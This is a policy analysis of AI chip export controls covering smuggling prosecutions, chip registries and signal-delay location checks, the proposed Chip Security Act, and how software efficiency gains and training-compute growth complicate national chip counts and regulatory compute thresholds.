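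Analysts disagree about how much effect the listing will have. Companies on the Entity List need licences, which BIS denies by default. But Commerce left out "Footnote 4", a designation that extends the restrictions to more foreign-made goods. McGuire argues that because TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, the listing has essentially no effect on Megaspeed's access to them. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* counters that a separate rule already covers advanced AI chips wherever they are made. That reading seems more convincing, and it implies that the omission matters mainly for lower-performance chips.

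Singapore has its own investigation, but Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said on 24 November that his government lacked full information on where the chips had ended up, according to The Straits Times' *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*. Singapore had asked the United States for information and received only some of it. No single government seems to have had a complete account. American investigators could ask Nvidia for its sales records, Singapore could question people in its own territory, and Malaysia and Indonesia had the import data.

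### A fraud case in Singapore

In an earlier case, Singapore prosecutors charged three men with fraud on 27 February 2025 over servers from Dell and Supermicro that probably contained Nvidia chips. They charged fraud because Singapore doesn't enforce American export controls, and they can prove it without knowing where the chips went.

According to the charge sheets described in CNA's *Probe on Nvidia exports*, two of the three men charged conspired in 2024 to deceive a server supplier by claiming that the items would go only to the "authorised ultimate consignee of end users". The third allegedly told a supplier in 2023 that the end user would be a company called Luxuriate Your Life. In a case like this, the end-user statement is the main evidence. Prosecutors need to show that it was false and that the accused meant to deceive, but they don't have to find the servers.

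The servers had gone from Singapore to Malaysia, and the authorities could not say whether they had stayed there. Law minister K Shanmugam said that Singapore had "no visibility beyond our borders" and had asked Malaysia and the United States for help. Even if all three men were convicted, the case would therefore not establish how many chips, if any, to add to a count of those in China.

Singapore's police brought a similar case in July 2026 against three companies in the Aperia group, which includes an official Nvidia cloud partner. The companies' officers allegedly told Dell, Supermicro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user. Bloomberg's source said some of the servers in the Shanghai data centre had first been sold to Aperia, but it is unclear whether the charges concern the same machines.

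American prosecutors have charged 17 people in six investigations since Trump returned to office for allegedly smuggling billions of dollars' worth of semiconductors. At $34,000 a chip, $2 billion would buy about 59,000 chips. If the allegations hold up, the prosecutions give a rough minimum for the amount smuggled, but that minimum also depends on how many investigators BIS has and which cases they choose.

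### Paying for tips

Singapore's 2025 investigation began with an anonymous tip, which led to raids on 22 locations. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the US Senate has passed, would pay people for tips like that. Informants whose original information led to a successful case would receive 10–30% of the fines collected, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*.

BIS would have 120 days to set up a secure website for reports. After receiving a credible report, it would have to open an investigation within 60 days and update the informant every 30 days. Employers could not fire or harass staff for lawfully reporting violations. The House still has to pass the bill, and if it does not do so before this Congress ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

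A warehouse worker or accountant can know things that don't appear in any official record, such as which boxes left the building after an inspection. The bill could help most with established server makers and distributors, which have assets the government can seize and staff who expect to find another job in the industry. It offers much less to someone who reports a shell company in Malaysia, because rewards come from collected fines, and a company that has already closed and emptied its bank account won't pay any.

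## Chip registries and location checks

No government seems to have had a full account of Megaspeed's chips. A chip registry would combine sales, import and inspection records into one list of individual chips. Location checks would then test, over a network, whether each chip is near its listed location.

### What a registry would record

A registry would follow each chip from the factory to the scrapyard, much as a vehicle register follows cars. Each stage needs its own report:

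| Event | Who would report it | What the report adds |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacture | Chip designer or packaging plant | Unique identifier, model and date |
| Sale or transfer | Both seller and buyer | New owner and address |
| Damage or repair | Owner and manufacturer | Whether the chip went back, and the identifier of any replacement |
| Retirement | Owner and recycler | The date the chip left the stock |

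A registry's identifier has to belong to the chip itself, because owners can move chips between servers and a printed serial number is easy to copy. Recent data centre GPUs (graphics processors, the type of AI chip that Nvidia makes) can already prove their identity cryptographically, according to Transformer's 2025 article *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. The chip signs a message with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm which chip signed it.

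A registry needs to check reports of retired chips especially carefully, because an owner who has sold 500 chips to a smuggler could report them as scrapped. The registry might require a recycler to confirm each chip's identifier.

Convergence Analysis, a research group, studied a possible American chip registry in 2024 and concluded that registering chips at the manufacturing stage would be fairly easy. Nvidia and AMD had more than 95% of the market for high-end AI chips, so the government would have to deal with only two or three companies. But most other designers rent out their chips instead of selling them, and a count of American compute would have to include those chips, especially Google's TPUs. The registry also couldn't produce a total for China, because Huawei's chips would never enter it.

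Transfers are harder to track. If a Malaysian cloud company sells 2,000 old H100s to a company in Thailand, the registry will be wrong unless one of them reports the sale, and neither is American. Convergence Analysis found American precedents for making domestic companies report transfers of military technology, but none for sales between two foreign companies. Washington could expand the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which applies US export rules to some foreign-made goods that depend on American technology, and cut off companies that didn't report. Convergence Analysis expected allies to push back strongly.

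A complete registry would also need to cover chips already sold. Nvidia could supply a starting list, but it often knows only the first buyer. The government could ask data centres for their chips' identifiers and make registration a condition of buying new chips, though owners of smuggled chips would have little reason to respond.

The census of existing chips would matter less over time because, at recent growth rates, the chips made in a registry's first two years would far outweigh all earlier ones. A government could therefore start by registering new chips and limit the census to large sites.

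### How many chips to audit

Owners can file false reports, so a registry would need random checks, as a nuclear-style chip account would. If a share $p$ of the listed chips is missing and inspectors check $n$ of them, the chance of finding at least one missing chip is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n.$$

| Share of chips missing | Checks for a 90% chance | Checks for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | 29 |
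| 5% | 45 | 59 |
| 1% | 230 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 2,995 |

For a given share, it hardly matters whether the list has 100,000 chips or 10 million.

Travel is a bigger problem for inspectors than the number of checks. Suppose 1 million chips are spread evenly over 200 foreign sites, and smugglers have emptied four of them, so 2% of the chips are missing. Inspectors need only 114 random checks for a 90% chance of finding a missing chip, but those checks would take them to about 87 sites. If they picked sites at random and checked every chip there, they would still need to visit about 87 sites for the same chance. Ten such visits would give them a 19% chance.

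In 2025 BIS had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia, according to the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. An officer visiting two sites a week would need about ten months to make 87 visits.

Other evidence, such as customs records and power use, can shorten the list of sites to visit. If it narrows the list to 20 sites that include the four empty ones, ten random visits to different sites on the list have a 96% chance of finding at least one empty site. Inspectors would still want to choose some visits at random from all sites, since smugglers could learn which patterns attract suspicion.

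### Measuring distance by signal delay

Location checks could cover far more chips than inspectors can visit. One popular design measures how long a chip takes to answer a message:

1. A trusted "landmark" server in a known place sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back.
3. The server verifies the signature, which shows which chip replied, and records the round-trip time.
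4. The server converts that time into a maximum distance.

The server uses a new number each time so that nobody can pass off an old reply as a fresh one. The maximum distance is

$$d_{\max} = \frac{v \times t}{2}$$

where $v$ is the signal's speed and $t$ the round-trip time. Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre, so a 10-millisecond round trip puts the chip within 1,000 km of the server. A more cautious inspector would use the speed of light in air, about 300 km per millisecond, in case part of the route is a radio link.

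| Round trip, milliseconds | Maximum distance in fibre | Maximum distance at the speed of light in air |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 km | 150 km |
| 10 | 1,000 km | 1,500 km |
| 20 | 2,000 km | 3,000 km |
| 50 | 5,000 km | 7,500 km |

The Chinese island of Hainan is almost 2,000 km from Singapore. If a server in Singapore gets a reply in 10 milliseconds from a chip that should be in Malaysia, the chip can't be in Hainan or on the Chinese mainland, even if the signal travelled at the speed of light in a vacuum. It could still be in Indonesia or Thailand. The test is much harder in Hanoi, which is roughly 140 km from the Chinese border. A server there would need a reply within about 1.4 milliseconds to rule out China at fibre speed.

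Real signals take longer than the formula assumes. Cables bend around coastlines, routers delay messages and the chip needs time to sign its reply. These delays make a chip look farther away than it is, so a chip in the right building may fail the test because of a slow connection. A chip in Shanghai can't pass by looking closer than it is, because its signal can't travel faster than light. Repeating the test and keeping the fastest reply reduces false alarms, and using several landmarks narrows down where the chip could be.

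Transformer notes that GPS signals don't get through data centre walls and are easy to fake. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), concludes that delay checks are much less precise than GPS but precise enough to help enforce export controls. It recommends combining them with a central registry. A server that has confirmed a chip's location would need the registry to check whether the chip should be there.

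### What the tests have shown so far

Developers have demonstrated delay-based location checks on Nvidia H100s, using Google cloud servers as landmarks. Transformer's account gives no accuracy figure. Google's parent company, Alphabet, already tracks its AI chips in a similar way to protect them from theft, according to two people cited in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*.

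The largest known deployment of location checks is Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, software that customers use to monitor their chips. It covers more than 100,000 data centre GPUs and estimates their location from server data and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Those GPUs equal about 1.4% of the 7 million Hopper and Blackwell chips that Nvidia said it had shipped by October 2025. A deployment of this size is evidence that the software can run on a large scale, but it doesn't establish how often the software gets a location wrong.

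If a government checked 1 million chips each week and even 0.1% of them failed for innocent reasons, officials would have 1,000 false alarms to sort through every week. A useful trial would place chips at known sites inside and outside the permitted area, then publish how often the check flagged chips that were inside and how often it passed chips that were outside.

A location check also has to confirm the chip's identity. Someone with physical access to a chip might extract its secret key and use it to pass off another device as that chip. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose recognising each chip by a fingerprint of its hardware instead. Their prototype correctly re-identified up to 100% of chips, but only in small-scale tests.

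### What a location check can't settle

A chip can't respond to a location check if it is in storage or if its owner has switched it off or disconnected it. Suppose a registry lists 10,000 chips at a site and 600 of them don't respond. They may be in boxes waiting for power, as new equipment often is, or they may be in another country.

Inspectors can still use this silence to decide which chips to check. If half of the 600 silent chips are gone, inspectors who check four of them at random have a 94% chance of finding at least one missing. Without the location data, they would need to check about 91 chips across the whole site to have the same chance. A registry could also set a deadline for connecting new chips, so that owners would have to explain a long silence.

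A chip's reply to a location check doesn't show who owns the chip or what it is doing. The chips that Alibaba rented from Megaspeed in Southeast Asia could have passed every location check. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* therefore treats a chip's location, user and use as three separate things to verify. To check the user, officials need customer records like those the November rule on remote access requires.

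Evidence of how chips are used would have to come from other data. Ansari cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95% accuracy from signals such as power draw and network traffic. That result comes from cooperating cloud providers, and nobody has systematically tested the method against an operator trying to disguise its work.

Engineers have suggested a less intrusive option in which chips confirm that their neighbours are still nearby. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* explains that this shows whether systems have stayed together but not where they are. It could reveal that someone had removed part of a cluster, but not that someone had moved the whole cluster abroad.

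### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act is one of three chip measures that congressional leaders agreed to attach to the 2027 defence bill. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that under the act's final version, the Commerce Department would require advanced AI chips sent abroad to have a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism that can prevent diversion to countries such as China.

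That allows very different systems. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three options in the November draft: inspections of facilities, attestations by companies, and "pings", in which a chip signals its location when it comes online. Attestations would add the least. If Commerce accepted them alone, the act might change little, because a company willing to divert chips would probably also sign a false statement, as prosecutors allege happened in the Singapore fraud cases.

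The version introduced in May 2025 focused more on the chip itself. It gave the industry 180 days to comply. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, it excluded consumer hardware and barred features that would weaken cybersecurity or disable a chip without due process. More invasive measures, such as slowing a chip down, would have to wait for a feasibility study.

The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* describes a bill that would require chipmakers to track their advanced processors and tell the government if they suspected that any had reached prohibited users. Under that description, companies would hold the routine location data and BIS would receive only reports of suspected diversion. BIS could use these reports to open cases, but not to count chips by country.

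The Atlantic Council, which supports the act, expected a larger role for BIS, with staff monitoring millions of data points a day. It also suggested that a trusted third party work with BIS and the chip companies as a monitor. The implementing rules would have to specify who gets the routine data. For a national count, BIS would need at least regular totals by country, model and owner. It would also need another source of data on chips inside the United States, because the act covers exports.

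### Can chipmakers do it?

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), whose members include Nvidia, said it could not support blanket mandates for on-chip mechanisms that it called "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". SIA (2026) also warned that rushed, unproven security features could undermine global trust in American chips.

Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the act and a former physicist who has designed chips, gave a different account to MIT Technology Review in November. He said when he discussed the technical details with Nvidia's representatives, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for comment, Newsroom America reports. Foster wants the act to pass, so his recollection alone is weak evidence.

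Nvidia's public record supports much of what he says. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the act, quotes the company as calling software location checks "technically feasible to develop". Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence in December 2025 and confirmed to Reuters that the software could show which country a chip was in, but wouldn't say whether it could help stop smuggling.

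On 30 November 2026 Nvidia required "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to install Fleet Intelligence. Nvidia plans to use it to verify the identity and location of chips during BIS inspections, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Nvidia will also visit sites after delivery to check that the chips are still there. It has not disclosed how it will penalise customers who refuse.

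After that announcement, it is hard to argue that location checks are infeasible. A stronger objection is that they are untested, because nobody has published error rates or shown how well the checks work against a determined smuggler. But the Center for AI Safety Action Fund points out that if the industry demands proof from a global deployment before it will accept a mandate, it may never get that proof. A phased requirement, beginning with large sites in high-risk countries, would produce some of the missing evidence.

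Nvidia's own programme doesn't make a law redundant. The programme doesn't cover chips from other designers, and a shell company that buys servers for resale isn't necessarily a neocloud. Nvidia can also change its terms when political pressure fades.

### Cost

*Location Verification for AI Chips* estimates that setting up delay checks and running them for several years would probably cost less than $1 million. A later IAPS estimate, reported by Transformer, is higher because it assumes 100 to 500 new landmark servers near major data centres. At $25,000 each per year, the servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million annually. Spread over 1 million exported chips, that is $2.50 to $12.50 per chip, compared with a price of about $34,000 for the chips in Megaspeed's customs records.

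Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology concluded in September 2026 that pings were the least expensive option in the bill, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), an Argentine report on Foster's interview. MIT Technology Review describes pings as the hardest to evade.

The staff needed to investigate alarms would probably cost more than the servers. IAPS found in July 2026 that BIS struggles to carry out its existing checks because it has a small budget and outdated technology. If Congress required location checks without giving BIS more staff, BIS would leave many alarms uninvestigated.

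Major changes to a chip's architecture usually take two to three years, which critics see as incompatible with the 180-day deadline in the 2025 bill. But IAPS thinks a software scheme could take as little as six months, because the key is already in the chip.

### Security and privacy

Any new feature that communicates with the outside world could give hackers another way in. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress proposed Chip Security Act threatens to create new cyber vulnerabilities* raised this objection to the 2025 bill. Nvidia made a similar argument that August, writing that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", as quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025).

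A delay check doesn't require reading the customer's data or controlling the chip, because the server only sends a number and receives a signature. Badly written software could still contain flaws, so outside experts should test it before companies install it on a million chips. The risk of flaws is a reason to design the software carefully, but not a convincing argument against every form of location check.

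Supporters admit that software checks can be fooled. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* says they are easier to fool than tamper-proof mechanisms built into the hardware, but calls them a cheap deterrent, particularly for large data centre projects. In a March 2026 letter published by Senator Tom Cotton's office, the bill's sponsors also acknowledged that "no tool is foolproof".

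A registry is a greater risk to privacy than a ping-based location check. The ping only places a chip within a circle hundreds of kilometres wide, which reveals little about a data centre, but a complete list of owners, purchases and addresses would be valuable to competitors and foreign spies. Companies could keep their own detailed records and give BIS only totals and suspicious cases, but BIS would then have to trust the companies' totals or audit them.

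### Will foreign buyers accept it?

In the summer of 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over suspected "tracking and positioning" functions in the H20, a chip the US government had just allowed it to sell in China again. 3DTested's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* reports that Nvidia denied its chips contained kill switches, backdoors or spyware. Location checks would make it harder for Nvidia to reassure Chinese customers, and perhaps buyers in countries friendly to both the US and China.

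Critics of the act argue that a government mandate would do more damage than voluntary tracking. DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* accepts that companies may have good commercial reasons to verify locations, but warns that a mandate would look like growing US government control over American AI technology. The difference between mandatory and voluntary tracking may matter less to buyers now that Nvidia itself requires tracking software and plans to use it in BIS inspections.

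According to NBC News' *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*, six companies argued the opposite in a letter to congressional leaders. They said better verification would bring faster export approvals, larger deals and access to new markets. That seems plausible for buyers in Malaysia or the Gulf, who may prefer a location check to a refusal or a long wait for a licence. The argument is weaker for buyers who mainly fear dependence on Washington.

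Few of those buyers can switch suppliers soon, because Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia and Chinese companies want most of them. Foreign governments could still respond by funding alternatives that would be ready in the 2030s. American companies would then lose sales, and a US registry would cover a smaller share of the world's chips.

The Chip Security Act would help locate chips but wouldn't disable them. Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling* reported in May 2025 that Foster's original plan also included preventing unlicensed chips from starting up. He now intends to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU and make each chip verify that licence before connecting. This makes the foreign-buyer objection harder to dismiss, because a customer who accepts a location check now can't be sure that a later law won't add a way to switch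 the chip off.

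## Tracking technology trends that change what a chip count means

A government with a perfect registry would know how many chips exist and where they are, but not what their owners can do with them. If a cloud company replaces 100,000 H100s with 100,000 Blackwell chips, the count stays the same but the computing power more than doubles. Even if the company keeps its H100s, its customers can train a better model on them next year, because training methods improve.

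### Faster chips, faster links and changing uses

Counting in H100-equivalents corrects for faster chips, but their speed doesn't rise smoothly. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the performance that a dollar of AI chip spending buys has grown by 49% a year since 2023, but it hardly changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Blackwell. An official who extrapolated from the flat period would have greatly underestimated the growth that followed.

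Besides memory, H100-equivalents leave out the links between chips, which matter because large models run on many chips at once. Denain and Wu (2026) note in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that the H800 matches the H100's peak speed but has worse memory and links. They assume that developers got only 15–35% of that peak in the main stages of training, less than Epoch AI normally assumes.

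In November 2026 Epoch AI published an index that includes memory and links. By that measure, the capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out tasks in many steps) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. A count in H100-equivalents would have understated the growth in capacity to run agents by a factor of almost 1.8.

Owners can also change what their chips are used for. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs, which produce the released models, took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024. The figures for two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, were 12.3% and 22.6%. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. Three companies are a small sample and the error ranges are wide, but a developer that spends 10% on final runs could triple its largest run without buying more chips. Customer demand, however, draws chips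 away from training. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for running models appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to run them.

### Effective compute

Better software is probably the largest of these trends, and it is the hardest to measure. Researchers combine it with physical compute in a quantity called effective compute, which Anson Ho explains in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*:

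$$E = G \times C$$

Here $C$ is the physical compute and $G$ is the efficiency gain since a base year. $G$ is the compute the old method needs to reach a given result, divided by the compute the new method needs. If the new method needs a third as much, $G$ is 3, and a training run of $10^{25}$ operations is equivalent to one of $3 \times 10^{25}$ operations in the base year.

Suppose a country keeps the same 1 million H100-equivalents for two years. If efficiency improves 3x a year, those chips can do as much at the end as 9 million could at the start. At 6x a year, they can do as much as 36 million could.

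| Physical stock | Value after two years at 3x a year | Value after two years at 6x a year |
|---|---|---|
| 670,000 | 6 million | 24 million |
| 1 million | 9 million | 36 million |
| 1.5 million | 13.5 million | 54 million |

The top and bottom rows apply Epoch AI's usual margin for chip estimates, a factor of 1.5 either way. After two years, the two efficiency rates give results that differ by a factor of four, so even the lowest count at 6x is well above the highest count at 3x. The choice of rate starts to matter more than the counting error after seven months.

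If two countries use equally good methods, $G$ cancels out when officials compare their stocks, so it wouldn't affect a ratio like the SCALE Act's 5% ceiling. It matters a great deal when officials compare a stock with a fixed level of danger, and it also matters if one country learns of improvements late. If methods improve 6x a year, a country that stayed four months behind would get about 45% less effective compute from the same chips.

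The table applies only to training. Running models has also become more efficient, by about 3x a year, according to an estimate quoted in the forum post *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. *The Price of Progress* (2025) derives that estimate from the falling price of using open-weight models (which anyone can download), after dividing out the effect of cheaper hardware.

### How fast does software improve?

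The 6x figure comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a study by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind. They combined results from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on one capability scale. They then assumed that a model's capability depends on its training compute $F$ like this:

$$\text{capability} = k \ln F + b$$

The slope $k$ measures how much capability extra compute buys, and $b$ rises as methods improve. To estimate $k$, they compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same recipe, and got an average of 0.168. Among leading models, $b$ rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of

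$$e^{0.297/0.168} \approx 6.$$

The weak point is $k$, which is estimated from three families of Meta's Llama models with four models in each. The Llama 2 family alone gives 4x a year, and the Llama 3.1 family alone gives 20x. Ho and colleagues distrusted the 20x figure but had no strong reason to drop it. Their full range is 1x (no progress) to 50x.

Other estimates are just as uncertain. Ho's survey lists two with a central value of 3x, one from his own team in 2024 and one from Whitfill, Snodin and Becker in 2025. His current guess is 10x, though he says it might change from day to day. The highest figure comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which found 16x or 60x in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), depending on how it averaged the data, and settled on 20x.

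| Estimate | Yearly gain | Range | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho's team, 2024 | 3x | 1.5–64x | The first stage of training |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | 3x | 2–40x | Mostly the first stage |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6x | 1–50x | Mostly the first stage |
| Ho's guess, February 2026 | 10x | 2–50x | All training |
| MIRI | 20x | 2–200x | Catching up with earlier models |

The first two ranges are 95% intervals and the last two are 80% intervals, so the last two would be even wider at 95%.

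MIRI's figure is high partly because it measures how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model falls. Followers need less compute because they can train on the leader's outputs or learn from the leader that something is possible. A government worried about smaller groups reaching a level of capability known to be dangerous should use this rate. To forecast what the leading developers will do next, it needs the rate at the frontier, which may be lower.

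In the LessWrong discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, one critic objected that the detailed results ranged from about 1.2x to 19,000x a year. The critic also blamed two models that used unusually large amounts of compute, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. Dropping both lowered the 60x figure to 44x and left the 16x figure unchanged, so the critic withdrew the objection about those models. The wide range is still a good reason not to rely on any single number.

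Even an accurate average might not apply to a small developer. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, with the older design it replaced. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in training runs of $10^{15}$ operations and 26 times as efficient at $3 \times 10^{16}$, according to Ho's account. If this advantage keeps growing at larger scales, multiplying a small developer's compute by the frontier's efficiency gain would overstate what the developer can do. But the experiments stopped at $10^{18}$ operations, and modern training runs are millions of times larger.

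The same study attributes 72% of the efficiency gains it measured (on a logarithmic scale) to that one design change. A ten-year average rate could therefore be badly wrong for the next two years.

### Training compute and the missing figures for 2026

The compute used to train leading language models has grown about 5x a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4x to 6x, according to Epoch AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the same rate and calculates that training runs would be about 3,000 times larger by 2030 if it continued.

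Growth may slow before then. Longer training runs account for about a third of the increase since 2018, but Epoch AI argues that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense and expects developers to reach that limit around 2027. The computing power of newly sold chips is growing only 2.5x a year. Training compute can grow faster than chip sales for a while, because the leading developers still use a minority of the world's AI compute, but not indefinitely.

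Nobody outside the companies can check whether the largest training runs kept growing 5x a year in 2026, because there are no comparable public figures for that year's leading closed models. The largest run on Epoch AI's public list is Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025 and which used about $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations. Growth of 5x a year would have brought the largest run to about $4 \times 10^{27}$ by November 2026. Extrapolation is a poor substitute for published figures because training compute doesn't always rise from one model to the next. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists an analysis of why OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for the earlier GPT-4.5.

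Open-weight models are easier to study. The best of them have trailed the best closed models by about four months since January 2026, slightly more than Epoch AI found in October 2025. For hacking skills, the lag is six to seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Once someone publishes a model's weights, a country that couldn't have trained the model can still run it. From then on, a government should pay more attention to the memory of that country's chips and the links between them than to the country's capacity for training.

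### How a government could follow these trends

Most of the evidence is public or for sale. *Intelligence in an Age of Data-Driven Competition*, a chapter from the American think tank Special Competitive Studies Project, cites a long-standing expert estimate that open sources could meet over 80% of the government's information needs in intelligence, military operations and other policy areas. It also warns that foreign organisations change or remove web pages once they learn who reads them, so analysts would have to save copies early.

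| Source | What analysts could learn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Research papers | New methods, model sizes, sometimes training compute | Companies can keep their best methods secret |
| Patents | Designs for chips, packaging and networks | Applications usually stay secret for 18 months |
| Job advertisements | Which chips and methods a company plans to use | Plans change |
| Tenders and company filings | Spending on chips and cloud services | Many buyers don't have to publish anything |
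| Model tests | What a released model can do | Unreleased models stay out of reach |
| Expert forecasts | A dated estimate that others can score | Experts rely on the same thin data |

Patents are more useful for tracking hardware than software. If software improves 6x a year, the compute needed for a given result falls by a factor of about 15 during the 18 months before a patent application becomes public. A new packaging method can take years to reach the market, so a patent for one may still give early warning.

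Company filings can provide figures that outsiders would otherwise have to guess. When MiniMax and Z.ai listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, they disclosed spending about $141 million and $216 million, respectively, on research compute over a year. Denain and Wu could then compare that spending with the estimated cost of the models the companies had released. Job advertisements could also be useful. If a developer that had always used Nvidia chips began hiring engineers to write software for Huawei's Ascend chips, that might be a sign that its next model would not depend on American hardware.

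Regular model tests could show whether progress is speeding up. Ho and colleagues simulated a sudden doubling in the pace of progress and found that their method usually detected it within two to three months. It also raised false alarms in 38% of simulations in which the pace didn't change. If one period in ten contained an acceleration and the method caught them all, fewer than a quarter of its alarms would be correct. An alarm is therefore enough reason to investigate, but not to change a rule automatically.

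On real data, the method detected a 1.95-fold speedup in progress in April 2024, just under the twofold threshold that Ho and colleagues had set for an alarm. An agency using the same threshold would have received no alert about this major change.

Forecasts are most useful when others can check them. In the LessWrong discussion, the critic of MIRI's estimate predicted how much compute the most efficient model would need by 29 September 2026 to score 65 on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The central forecast was $3 \times 10^{23}$ operations, with an 80% interval from $6 \times 10^{22}$ to $10^{24}$. A government could ask a panel for dozens of such forecasts and give more weight to the people with the best records. It would have to keep the test unchanged so that the forecasts could be scored.

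### What chip counts missed about DeepSeek

The Chinese developer DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, about four months after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. R1 came close to OpenAI's o1 on some benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that R1 took $4 \times 10^{24}$ operations to train, a tenth of its speculative figure for o1.

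A count of China's chips could not have ruled this out. At 25% of their peak 16-bit speed, 2,000 H800s would perform that many operations in about three months. CNAS's central estimate is that 70 times as many chips were smuggled into China in 2024 alone. The experiments behind R1 probably needed much more compute than the final run, but still only a small part of what the national stock could provide.

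Analysts disagree about how DeepSeek managed with so little compute. Ordinary progress in software explains some of it. Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o, which came out in May 2024, eight months before R1. At Ho's guess of 10x a year, the compute needed would have fallen by a factor of 4.6 in that time. Software would have had to improve by about 32x a year to explain the whole tenfold difference.

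DeepSeek may have closed the rest of the gap through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek of distilling its Claude models, though this doesn't establish how DeepSeek trained R1. Epoch AI guesses that distillation can cut a developer's compute needs severalfold, but probably not tenfold across a broad range of skills. It also notes that reasoning models usually need large-scale training by trial and error, which distillation can't fully replace.

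The gap may also be smaller than it looks. If o1 took $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations instead of $4 \times 10^{25}$, ordinary progress at Ho's rate would explain almost all of the gap. Developers can tune models to do well on particular benchmarks, so R1 may have been further behind o1 in everyday use. A secret stock of chips seems the least necessary explanation. DeepSeek may have had one and used it for experiments, but the final run didn't require it.

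DeepSeek's V3.2-Exp, released in September 2025, took about $3.8 \times 10^{24}$ operations to train, almost the same as R1, but scored 65.9 on Artificial Analysis's index. R1 appears to have scored between 40 and 45, judging by the release dates in MIRI's data. An official who tracked only DeepSeek's training compute would have missed the improvement made in the eight months between the two releases.

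A national chip count is more useful for judging which country is likely to lead than for judging what a follower can't do. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that the overall compute gap between American and Chinese developers has not changed much, and that this is why the capability gap hasn't either. Anthropic alone spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (Z.ai) combined. Developers with more compute can also run more experiments, and researchers writing for Epoch AI found that the largest past advances in algorithms needed a lot of compute to develop and test.

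### Why legal thresholds go out of date

Laws often use a fixed amount of compute to decide which models to regulate. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than $10^{25}$ operations. Epoch AI estimates that R1 and V3.2-Exp both fall below that level.

Legislators have to lower a threshold like this as software improves if they want to keep covering models above a certain level of capability. If they want to cover only the few developers at the frontier, they have to raise it as training runs grow.

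| Purpose | What $10^{25}$ should become after two years |
|---|---|
| Cover the same capability, if software improves 3x a year | $1.1 \times 10^{24}$ |
| Cover the same capability, if software improves 6x a year | $2.8 \times 10^{23}$ |
| Cover only the frontier, if training compute grows 5x a year | $2.5 \times 10^{26}$ |

The last two numbers differ by a factor of 900. Setting the threshold at the lower one would also cover very many developers, since 5,000 H100s running at 40% of peak speed could finish a training run of that size in under two days. A regulator concerned about dangerous capabilities would probably do better to set a moderate compute threshold and test smaller developers' models when there is a specific reason to worry.

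Chip speed thresholds have other problems. Chip designers build up to the limit, as Nvidia did with the H800. New number formats can raise a chip's official rating much faster than its usefulness. Once a rival can make chips as fast as the limit allows, denying it slightly faster ones achieves less.

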